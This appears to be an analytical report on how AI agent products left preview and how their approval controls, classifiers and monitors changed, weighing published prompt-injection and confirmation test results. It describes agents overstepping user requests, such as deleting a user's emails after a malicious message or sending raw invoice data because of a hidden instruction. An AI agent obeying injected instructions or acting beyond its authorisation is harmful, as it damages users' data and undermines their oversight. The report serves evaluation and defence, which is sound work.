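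In January, OpenAI said it would release Operator more widely once it was confident in its safety at scale. In July, it said it had strengthened the preview's controls, but that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because of its expanded tools and broader reach. *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*, a news report archived on News Sniffer, reports that OpenAI acknowledged "more risks than with previous models".

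It would be hard to argue that OpenAI dropped the label because the risk had fallen. These statements could be consistent if total risk rose only because there were more users. For example, halving the chance of a harmful mistake while multiplying the number of users by ten would make each user safer but still cause five times as many mistakes. But OpenAI also attributed the higher risk to the tools, and a terminal and access to email raise the risk for each person who uses them.

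OpenAI removed the warning label but kept Operator's main controls, including confirmation prompts, takeover mode, watch mode and the refusal of bank transfers. Users could also delete all browsing data and log out of every website with one click. The controls were more useful to keep than the label, since a confirmation prompt can actually stop a mistaken purchase.

OpenAI still used one such label, describing the agent's ability to make slideshows as a beta feature because the formatting could look rudimentary. It did not label the agent's ability to spend the user's money this way.

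The launch post also told users "you're always in control", on the grounds that the agent asked for permission and that they could interrupt it at any point. Privacy International questioned this claim in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, asking what permissions the agent needs when a user tells it to look at a calendar, how it manages them and what other data it processes. These are fair questions, because a user who can interrupt the agent may not know what data it has already read.

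OpenAI expected to keep adjusting "the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while ensuring that it was safe. It didn't say whether users would need to supervise the agent more or less, but the goal of making it more useful suggests less.

OpenAI made one such adjustment with a later agent, ChatGPT Work, launched in 2026. Android Authority reported that it was designed to work on complex tasks for hours, and that users could follow its progress, redirect it and approve certain actions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, OpenAI stressed that users set the agent's access, how often it reports back and which actions need their approval. In 2025, OpenAI had mostly decided which actions needed approval itself, by training its earlier agent to ask before consequential ones. Leaving that decision to users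 gives careful users more control, but it also means that users in a hurry are less protected.

### Claude in Chrome and automatic approval

Anthropic moved more slowly with its browser extension, later renamed Claude in Chrome. It called the extension experimental when the pilot opened on 26 August 2025, and by the end of September it had admitted everyone on the Max plan's waiting list. It opened a beta to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to every paid plan on 18 December.

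In 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the end of the preview. The announcement reports tests of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July, so the label stayed on until at least that date, 332 days after the preview began.

During the pilot, Anthropic warned about prompt injection and said it had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. When it announced that release, it said better defences had given it the confidence to go ahead. It had trained Claude on a growing library of attacks and built probes that scan web content for hidden instructions before Claude acts on it. It had also added a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match. In Anthropic's tests against professional attackers, the attacks' success rate fell from 16.7% with the best safeguards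 of November 2025 to 0.3% or less with the new ones.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could show that the risk it had warned about had fallen. The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic had already opened the beta to all paying subscribers in December 2025, when its best safeguards were still close to those that did badly in the later test. It may not have known about this weakness, since it developed the harder test afterwards. But limited access had protected most people during the preview, and that protection ended at least seven months before Anthropic removed the label.

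The classifier also changed who approves Claude's actions. In the pilot, Claude asked the user before taking high-risk actions such as publishing or purchasing. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic didn't recommend the optional autonomous mode.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes that replaced this arrangement:

- In "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", Claude asks the user before it acts.
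- In "Automatically approve", the classifier reviews each action. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking at every step.
- In "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", Claude doesn't pause and no software checks its actions.

Automatic approval is the default in the extension's new side panel, which runs as a Cowork session. Anthropic gave this panel to Max and Team subscribers first and planned to extend it to Pro. Users who prefer manual approval need to select it only once, because the panel saves the choice. People who know about this option keep the old control, but many users never change a default.

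Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says the new mode is meant to provide "fewer interruptions while maintaining oversight". When Claude is about to submit a form or send a message, the classifier, rather than a person, now usually checks the action first.

Relying more on a classifier and less on user approval may improve protection against attacks. In 2025, Willison doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks of browser agents. If he was right, Anthropic gave up little protection by asking them less often. A classifier applies the same check to the fortieth form as to the first, and it may detect a hidden instruction that the user never sees.

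Using the classifier is less obviously an improvement over asking the user when the danger is a misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks Claude to tell Anna that a meeting has moved, and the address book contains two Annas. The classifier may well allow an email to the wrong Anna because the email appears to match the request, but the user would probably spot the mistake if asked.

Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It has made automatic approval the default, but its permissions guide advises users to "stay close" or consider switching back to manual approval when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. These include some of the most common browser tasks, such as sending messages, which an office worker may do all day.

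Other controls became stricter. Claude may not create accounts or permanently delete emails in any of the three modes. The ban on deletions addresses a failure in a test before the pilot, when a malicious email got Claude to delete a user's messages. In every mode, Claude must also get explicit permission before it changes permission settings or enters potentially sensitive information into a website.

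Anthropic relaxed its rule on financial sites. The pilot blocked them, but its page *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says that Claude asks for permission before visiting them. The same page strongly advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts, but the permission request leaves that decision to the user.

Anthropic's descriptions of the rules also conflict. The permissions guide lists purchases among the actions Claude may never take, but the announcement of the new side panel says Claude asks before making one, so a user would have to try a purchase to find out which rule applies.

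Despite the general release, it is not clear that the label has fully come off. The permissions guide and the safety page still describe Claude in Chrome as "in beta in the Chrome browser". Both also list automatic approval as the default, so the controls changed before the label had disappeared everywhere.

Anthropic also reduced how much attention Claude needed before general release. In September 2025, three weeks into the pilot, it let Claude keep working while the user was in another tab. It then added notifications for when Claude needed permission. In November it added scheduled tasks and a mode in which Claude carries out a whole workflow after the user approves a plan. These features made delegation more useful, but they also meant that users had stopped watching much of the work before the new classifier arrived.

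### Claude Code, Codex and Cowork

Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, about three months after its first preview. By default, Claude Code still asked before making changes. Anthropic later added an auto mode with the same kind of classifier it now uses in Chrome, so in this case the larger change to the user's role came well after the preview.

OpenAI removed Codex's research-preview label in October 2025, about five months after launch. The strongest of the original limits, the lack of internet access, had already become optional in June, when OpenAI let users turn access on.

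Cowork's preview was also short, ending on 9 April 2026, when Anthropic made the product generally available on macOS and Windows. The main new control let Enterprise administrators turn Cowork on for particular teams and restrict features by department. This dealt with Syracuse University's complaint about having a single switch for everyone, but it gave individual subscribers no new protection against Claude deleting their files.

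At the launch, Anthropic told Axios that it intended Cowork to keep users in the loop so they could steer. During the preview, it added scheduled tasks and a way to assign work from a phone. On 23 March, it let Cowork operate the user's own computer, including while the user was away. When Anthropic declared Cowork generally available seventeen days later, this fairly powerful feature still had its own research preview label.

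Cowork kept changing after general release. From July 2026, it could run remotely, so it kept working after the user closed the laptop and ran scheduled tasks with no device online. In September, Anthropic began offering Cowork's abilities in every conversation without asking the user to choose a mode first, so a person who opened Claude to ask a question could end up using an agent without looking for one.

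The table gives the length of each preview, counting beta stages as part of it.

| Product | Label began | Label ended | Duration | What happened to the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | July 2025, when ChatGPT agent replaced it | 175 days | Main controls stayed; the agent gained tools and a larger audience |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | May 2025 | About 3 months | Still asked before changes by default; auto mode came later |
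| Codex | May 2025 | October 2025 | About 5 months | Internet access became optional during the preview |
| Claude in Chrome | 26 August 2025 | After 24 July 2026; some help pages still say beta | At least 332 days | Automatic approval became the default in the new side panel; some actions banned in every mode |
| Cowork | 12 January 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 87 days | Administrators gained controls for teams and features |

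The length of the previews didn't closely match the apparent danger of the products. Claude in Chrome had the longest preview, which makes sense for an agent that reads untrusted websites while logged in to the user's accounts. Cowork could also read untrusted material, and it could delete local files, but its preview was less than a third as long, perhaps because Anthropic could build on its experience with Claude Code.

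### Muse and Dots

In September 2026, Meta and OpenAI launched personal agents that connect to a user's apps and keep working in the cloud while the user does something else. The Business Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* mention no preview or beta label for either product.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September, with a free version available through its own app or WhatsApp. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, said the company had delayed the release in April to make the agent more secure. He said the extra work had brought it to "the minimum bar" for releasing it to the public, but admitted it was impossible to promise there would never be a mistake.

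A delay has an advantage over a preview because the public isn't exposed to faults that the company finds in the meantime. Meta used its own employees as testers, and The Business Times reported that some were still describing serious security flaws in the week of the launch. Outsiders can learn very little from the phrase "minimum bar" about how safe Muse had become. Anthropic's aim for its Chrome pilot was vague, but it at least specified something to measure.

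Meta also gave up the chance to find rare faults while the audience was small. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites the research firm Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. At one task per download, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have occurred about 280 times.

Muse does ask for approval before sending an email or buying something, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026). A separate agent monitors its planned actions and in certain cases tells it to seek authorisation. This is a good use of automatic checking because it can bring a doubtful action to a person's attention. But users can give lasting permission, and Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes a man who chose "allow always" without realising what he had allowed.

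OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. At first it offered them only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers in certain markets, a narrower release than Meta's, though Business Premium cost only $20 a month, according to CBS News. OpenAI called them "always-on agents built to handle everything", and Altman compared using one to delegating work to a chief of staff. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that users would soon be able to control several of them, which may make it hard to keep up with what each one is doing.

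The most useful control on Dots applies when they have no assigned task. They can then do research in the user's connected apps, but The Indian Express reported that they cannot send messages, change anything in the apps or control the browser. This limit protects users when they are least likely to be watching. Once the user assigns a task, the agent can act, and the user has to rely more on OpenAI's assurance that people can step in at any time.

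According to CBS News, an OpenAI safety executive said the day before the launch that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its authorised task. Dots run on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was evidently willing to hold back a model that might go beyond its instructions. But Altman described the newer model as only "a little bit worse" on a few tests, which implies that the model behind Dots cleared the bar by a small margin.

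Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, said in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that leading companies had rushed such products to market without sufficient security. "Rushed" is a little harsh on Meta, which had held Muse back for months, although complaints from its staff suggest it could have waited longer.

Unlike Muse and Dots, Claude Duet had a research preview label. Yet Mynavi News found that Duet and Muse both ask before sending a message or making a purchase, and that they compete for some of the same small businesses. The label reflected Anthropic's choice to call its agent unfinished, and its absence from Meta's Muse doesn't show that Muse was the more mature product.

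### Better safeguards or more convenience?

Developers may have relaxed the controls because better safeguards made them less necessary, or because customers found them annoying. If safeguards were the reason, developers probably relaxed each control only after introducing a safeguard that could replace it. If convenience was the reason, they probably removed the prompts that interrupted people most first, whether or not anything replaced them.

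The classifier in Claude in Chrome is good evidence that Anthropic cared about safeguards as well as convenience. Anthropic reported a large improvement in resistance to attacks, and it kept some bans and permission requests that the classifier could in theory have replaced. Automatic approval also uses more of a subscriber's allowance than the other modes, because the extra checking takes computing power. If Anthropic had cared only about convenience, it could have made "Skip all approvals" the default, which would have used less computing power and interrupted users even less.

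The loss of plan approval is harder to explain this way. In the older side panel, a user who chose manual approval could review and edit a plan that listed the websites Claude would visit, then let it work within those limits. In the Cowork panel, Claude may ask a question or two before starting, then requests approval for each action unless the user allows all actions on a particular website. Anthropic said it introduced the new panel so people could continue the same session on other devices, a reason unrelated to safety.

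Reviewing a plan was a reasonable compromise between reading every request and reading none. Without it, manual approval becomes more tedious and the default more attractive, because a user willing to check one plan may not want to check thirty clicks.

In some cases, convenience also came first. Anthropic let Claude work in background tabs before it had the new classifier, and OpenAI allowed Codex onto the internet during its preview. When OpenAI replaced Operator, it added tools that it admitted had raised the overall risk. The new agent was more convenient because it could do more, but OpenAI kept the approval steps.

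The two motives can also work together, since a developer that improves its safeguards can use the improvement to make the product safer or to let the agent do more unattended at the same risk. Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude in Chrome users got some of both, at least where attacks are concerned. OpenAI improved the safeguards for ChatGPT agent but, by its own account, still ended up with more risk than before.

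## What developers' own tests of the safeguards show

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they had strengthened their safeguards by the time their previews ended, and both published test results that help outsiders judge these statements. Most of the tests measure what the agent does, such as whether it asks before sending an email. A confirmation prompt also depends on the user noticing errors, such as a wrong address, but few of the tests measure whether users would.

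### Operator's mistakes and requests for approval

Before OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, the company turned off the agent's safeguards and gave it 100 prompts resembling the tasks OpenAI expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: Operator ordered the wrong food, emailed the wrong person, twice removed labels from a large batch of emails, and set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

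The reminder error is perhaps the most worrying of these, because a user who would carefully check a payment might not think to check something that seems as routine as a calendar entry.

With five serious errors in only 100 prompts, the true error rate for tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The prompts were also OpenAI's guess at how people would use a product it had not yet released.

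OpenAI then tested the agent with its safeguards on, using 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action. It measured confirmation recall, the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asks. The average was 92%, so Operator went ahead without asking about one time in twelve when it should have asked, and users had no chance to approve those actions first. The seriousness of these failures depends on which actions were involved, since an unapproved purchase matters more than an unapproved calendar entry, but OpenAI reported only the average.

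Recall also doesn't measure unnecessary prompts. An agent that asked for confirmation before every click would score 100% but be useless. OpenAI didn't report how often Operator asked when it didn't need to.

OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks in one internal test and 94% of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, in another. But in a test of harmless requests, Operator answered only 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on. OpenAI said it had made Operator especially cautious for the first release. This is good evidence that the preview label reflected real caution, since OpenAI was willing to make the product more annoying to make it safer.

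### What a 90% cut in risk assumes

OpenAI said confirmations had reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It did not publish the calculation, but its other figures allow a rough check.

A confirmation prompt prevents a serious error only if the agent asks and the user then notices what is wrong. Starting from five serious errors per 100 tasks, the number left is:

Serious errors left = 5 × (1 − recall × share the user catches)

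With recall at 92%, the result depends heavily on the user:

| Share of errors shown that the user catches | Serious errors left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 92% |
| 98% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 75% | 1.6 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.9 | 23% |

To get a 90% reduction this way, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they are shown. OpenAI may have assumed they would catch all of them, since its figure is so close to the recall score. It may also have weighted errors by severity, in which case its calculation was different.

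Someone who delegates one task a day would see one or two serious errors a year if they catch everything, and about ten if they catch half. Making the agent ask more reliably would not help the second person much, because even perfect recall would only reduce serious errors from 2.7 to 2.5 per 100 tasks.

The calculation assumes that Operator should have asked for approval before each of the five errors, which is likely for the email and the food order but less certain for the reminder. It also assumes that Operator is as likely to ask when it has made a mistake as when it hasn't. But an agent that misunderstands what an action does may also fail to see that the action needs approval.

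Watch mode or a refusal might prevent some errors that the formula counts, so the real number could be lower. The small sample also makes the underlying rate of serious errors uncertain. If it were 2%, users who caught half of the errors they were shown would be left with about one per 100 tasks, and if it were 11%, they would be left with about six. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than this early version of Operator, which would reduce every number in the table but not the share of the work that OpenAI left to the user.

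### ChatGPT agent asked about payments but refused fewer transfers

OpenAI repeated the confirmation test when it launched ChatGPT agent six months later. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a recall of 91.0% for the new agent, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of limitations in the test. The original Operator scored 90.8%, and a later version built on the o3 model scored 92.1%. OpenAI had reported 92% for the original Operator in January, so differences of about a point between these agents probably mean very little.

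This time OpenAI also reported results for the actions where a missing prompt would do the most damage. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions, such as those on a cloud document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. These rates are much higher than the average, and in the situations OpenAI tested, they gave the user a chance to stop these actions almost every time.

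OpenAI kept its rule against transfers between accounts when it replaced Operator, but the new agent was worse than both versions of Operator at refusing what OpenAI called high-stakes financial activities, which include such transfers. In tests, it refused 89% of them, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version.

The high recall on financial transactions is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that wrongly agrees to a transfer should still ask the user before completing it. But when the agent asks about a transfer it should have refused, OpenAI is relying on the user to stop a transfer it had promised the agent would refuse.

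For two other risks, OpenAI relied on a few manual tests. ChatGPT agent did not mistakenly share sensitive data in any of the eight tasks where OpenAI thought this likely, and it refused all ten requests to make decisions about matters such as housing or credit from highly sensitive personal data. However, eight tasks can reveal only a common fault, because an agent that leaked data in a quarter of such tasks would still have a 10% chance of passing all eight.

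### OpenAI's tests of prompt injection

OpenAI tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without defences, the agent was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding written instructions to the model's prompt reduced this to 47%, and the final model, which OpenAI had made more resistant, was susceptible in 23%.

These scenarios were harder than ordinary browsing, so 23% is not the chance that a random website will hijack the agent. OpenAI checked the remaining cases by hand and found only one truly concerning, which Operator's screen monitor caught. But OpenAI knew about all 31 scenarios while it was developing the defences, and a new attack may well succeed more often.

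In its developer's test, the monitor detected 76 of 77 injection attempts, and the one it missed had not succeeded against Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. If false alarms were spread evenly across screens, a grocery order that took forty screens would have about a 13% chance of an unnecessary pause, which seems tolerable given the attacks the monitor detects.

OpenAI said it had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a single day, after testers found new attacks. The company fairly presented this as proof that it could respond quickly. But 79% is probably the better guide to how well the monitor detects unfamiliar attacks, because it was the rate before OpenAI adapted the monitor to the new ones.

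In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was replacing the model behind Operator with the o3 version. It left the monitor unchanged. OpenAI reported that the new model's susceptibility on the same injection test was 20%, an improvement of three percentage points, or about one of the 31 scenarios.

OpenAI used different tests for ChatGPT agent and reported the share of attacks that the model resisted:

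| Test in the visual browser | Original Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protects data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Does not fetch private data for an attacker | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but the o3 version of Operator was better at protecting data. ChatGPT agent failed in a third of the cases where an attacker wanted it to fetch private information. This is concerning because the product's main new features included access to a user's email and files.

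These figures are for the model alone. In the product, an attack would also have to get past the monitors, confirmations and watch mode. At launch, OpenAI also disabled ChatGPT's memory for the agent and restricted what the terminal could send and receive over the internet, although it said it might revisit these limits. OpenAI didn't report how many attacks would get through all the defences together.

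Attacks through outside content remain harder for OpenAI to prevent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates when attackers put their instructions directly into a chat, and higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools and external content. An agent that reads websites and email is constantly exposed to attacks of the second kind.

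### Claude in Chrome and the 11.2% objection

Anthropic published its first results for browser attacks when it launched the Chrome pilot. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes 123 test cases representing 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wants, was 23.6% (roughly 29 cases) without the new safeguards and 11.2% (roughly 14 cases) with them.

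Anthropic also tried four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in parts of a web page that people can't see. The new safeguards reduced these attacks' success rate from 35.7% to zero.

Willison argued that 11.2% was "still a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining that releasing such an agent was a good idea without completely reliable protection. But he credited Anthropic with being more open about the danger than any other company he had seen.

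His objection makes most sense from an attacker's point of view. Emailing 1,000 people costs almost nothing, and if all their agents read the email and 11.2% fail to resist the attack, the attacker gets into about 112 accounts.

But a user's risk also depends on how often the agent encounters an attack. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, an agent that fell for 11.2% of them would be fooled about once every 90,000 pages. Nobody knew the real frequency, though it was likely to rise with the number of users. The word "catastrophic" was probably too strong for a pilot the size of Anthropic's first, but it would be much easier to defend for an agent that millions of people use.

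Willison acknowledged that Anthropic's announcement partly answered his objection. The company had run all its tests in the optional autonomous mode, whereas by default users also had to approve high-risk actions. With the default settings, attacks should therefore have succeeded less than 11.2% of the time, but Anthropic gave no figure for them.

This answer only works if users recognise a suspicious request, which Willison doubted. He and Anthropic disagreed more about whether users would catch what the safeguards missed than about the 11.2% figure. Anthropic later weakened its answer by making automatic approval the default in the new side panel. The case for the product then had to rest on its technical defences.

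Those defences did improve. In November 2025, Anthropic tested the extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, its new model at the time, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with those from the start of the pilot, and 1.4% with the improved ones. The results for three other models were similar, with success rates of around 2% with the new safeguards.

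The pilot's safeguards had halved the attack success rate in August, but in this test they made hardly any difference to Opus 4.5. They may have been well suited to the attacks Anthropic already knew about but much less useful against an attacker that could keep trying.

Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk". The 1.4% figure is the success rate per attempt, not the chance that a determined attacker, who can try many times, will succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next, so the true chance is probably lower than 76%.

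### Why the Chrome figures do not form a series

By general release in 2026, no attack in the test Anthropic had developed for the pilot succeeded against its newest models, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and reported results from a harder one, which used attacks by professional red-teamers, people a company asks to find weaknesses in its products.

| Reported | Test | Model | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
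|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Claude in the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 2026 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% |

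The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in the last column rises from 1.4% in November 2025 to 16.7% in 2026 because Anthropic gave the model a harder test. The company used the same safeguards both times, the strongest available in November. The column, which starts at 11.2% and ends near zero, therefore can't be read as a single trend in risk.

Anthropic also changed how it ran the tests. In November, it had tested the models without extended thinking, a setting that lets them reason longer before acting. In 2026, it turned thinking on for every model because it could not turn it off for Fable 5. The model that had judged whether each attack succeeded was no longer available, so Anthropic used a more capable system and checked the successful attacks by hand. It said the new method produced fewer false positives, which would by itself tend to lower the reported success rates.

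In both later tests, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered. If Claude never opened a malicious email, for example, Anthropic excluded that attempt from the results. This is a sensible way to measure how well a model resists attacks, but it doesn't measure the risk per task, which also depends on what the agent opens.

Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable. Switching from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 3.8% without additional safeguards, so better model training accounted for most of the improvement. The probes and the classifier then stopped the remaining attacks. A few attacks still succeeded against Fable 5, all in what Anthropic called low-severity scenarios.

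Anthropic deserves some credit for replacing a test on which it could have kept reporting 0% with one on which its earlier product did badly. It has since added another figure to the extension's help page, less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, from an internal test combining known attack techniques. Customers can't tell from that figure and the 0.3% for Fable 5 which model is safer, because the two results come from different tests.

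### Testing the software that replaces the user

Anthropic has tested automatic approval in more detail in Claude Code than in Chrome. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data. The system also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

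The 17% is the most informative figure because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted, though with only 52 examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to clean something up does not necessarily give permission to overwrite earlier work. The example of the two Annas shows the same weakness.

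Anthropic's system could have missed fewer dangerous actions if the company had accepted more interruptions for users. The system starts with a quick filter, which on its own missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower check of the actions the filter flags reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4%, or about 810 fewer per 10,000 ordinary actions, but raises the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

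That may be a reasonable trade-off, since few people would keep using a system that stopped them 850 times. Anthropic said automatic approval was a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. It later made auto mode the default on most of its plans, so new users got it whether they would otherwise have turned off the checks or reviewed every action.

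Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several newer tests to justify that change. In one, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6%.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret. Among these, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The secret attacks make this test more convincing than one in which the developer has seen every question, such as OpenAI's 31 scenarios.

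Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, which used a similar automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded.

The comparison with OpenAI deserves some caution because Anthropic commissioned it, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test also provides little evidence about the classifier. Even with all permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, which is less informative than 720 different scenarios. With no successes in 72 scenarios, Claude could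 still be vulnerable to as many as 4% of scenarios of the same kind.

Willison (2026) had become more favourable in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, where he accepted that automatic approval was better than constantly asking people to click "OK". He noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He had called a similar figure catastrophic in 2025, but that was the share of attacks that succeeded. The 11% is the share of dangerous commands that the classifier would fail to stop if Claude tried to run them, which is much less alarming if Claude rarely tries.

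Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when Claude is making high-stakes changes to systems that a company's customers depend on.

### How many developers publish such tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a lot of material that critics can use, more than most of their competitors have. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information available by the end of 2025 on 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

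Only four of the agents had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A company that builds a browser agent on another company's model can cite that model's safety tests, but those tests don't show whether the agent will ask before buying something. That depends on the tools, permissions and instructions the company has added.

Developers of more autonomous agents did not reliably disclose more. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy in the AI Agent Index, only four had developers who had published any safety evaluation of the agent, according to the index's *Further Details* page. Perplexity's Comet browser was among the most autonomous agents in the index. Staufer and colleagues found that it worked without approval steps once a user had given it a task, and they found no safety evaluation specific to it.

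Developers may run tests that they don't publish. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some developers may not have pointed out a document that existed. The index also predates Anthropic's 2026 results, so it is a better guide to when most of these agents were launched than to the present.

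Developers can also benefit commercially from not publishing their safeguard test results. Willison called Anthropic's published figure of 11.2% catastrophic, but he had no number to criticise for companies that published nothing. Developers had published capability scores for nine of the 30 agents, so some evidently had time for testing when the results would help sell the product.

Outside testing of an agent may not cover the user's control over it. The Index's entry for ChatGPT agent lists tests by SecureBio of whether the agent could help someone create a biological threat. Those tests don't address mistakes such as emailing the wrong person. Outsiders have found ways around agents' approval steps and other safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that testers it had engaged before Operator's launch identified important vulnerabilities.

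OpenAI has since begun to cover some of these risks in its reports on general models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has a section on avoiding accidental data destruction, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds one on user confirmations during computer use. This is sensible because the same model may now answer a question in one conversation and operate a browser in the next. But a customer who wants to know how well a particular agent asks for approval may have to find out which model it runs on to know which report to read.

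## How people respond to approval prompts

OpenAI's claimed 90% cut in risk would require Operator's users to catch about 98% of the errors they are shown. Researchers have since tested several kinds of agent and found that the people supervising them caught a far smaller share of errors.

### Approving one action at a time

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny the actions of an agent that handled email, cloud documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made twelve decisions, and in six of them the agent was about to break a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wanted an auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name looked fine, but a hidden instruction in a vendor's note had led the agent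 to fill the file with raw invoice rows.

Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The prompt left out the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps. Real users might remember what they had asked for and so do somewhat better.

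*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

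Some of the overreach they allowed was arguably harmless. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. They blocked about 68% of the remaining overreach. Twelve let the agent read private messages and 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, which is harder to excuse, although nobody's real files were at stake.

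The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that did nothing if approved. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing approval prompts with its own software, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and people working on their own projects would probably be more careful.

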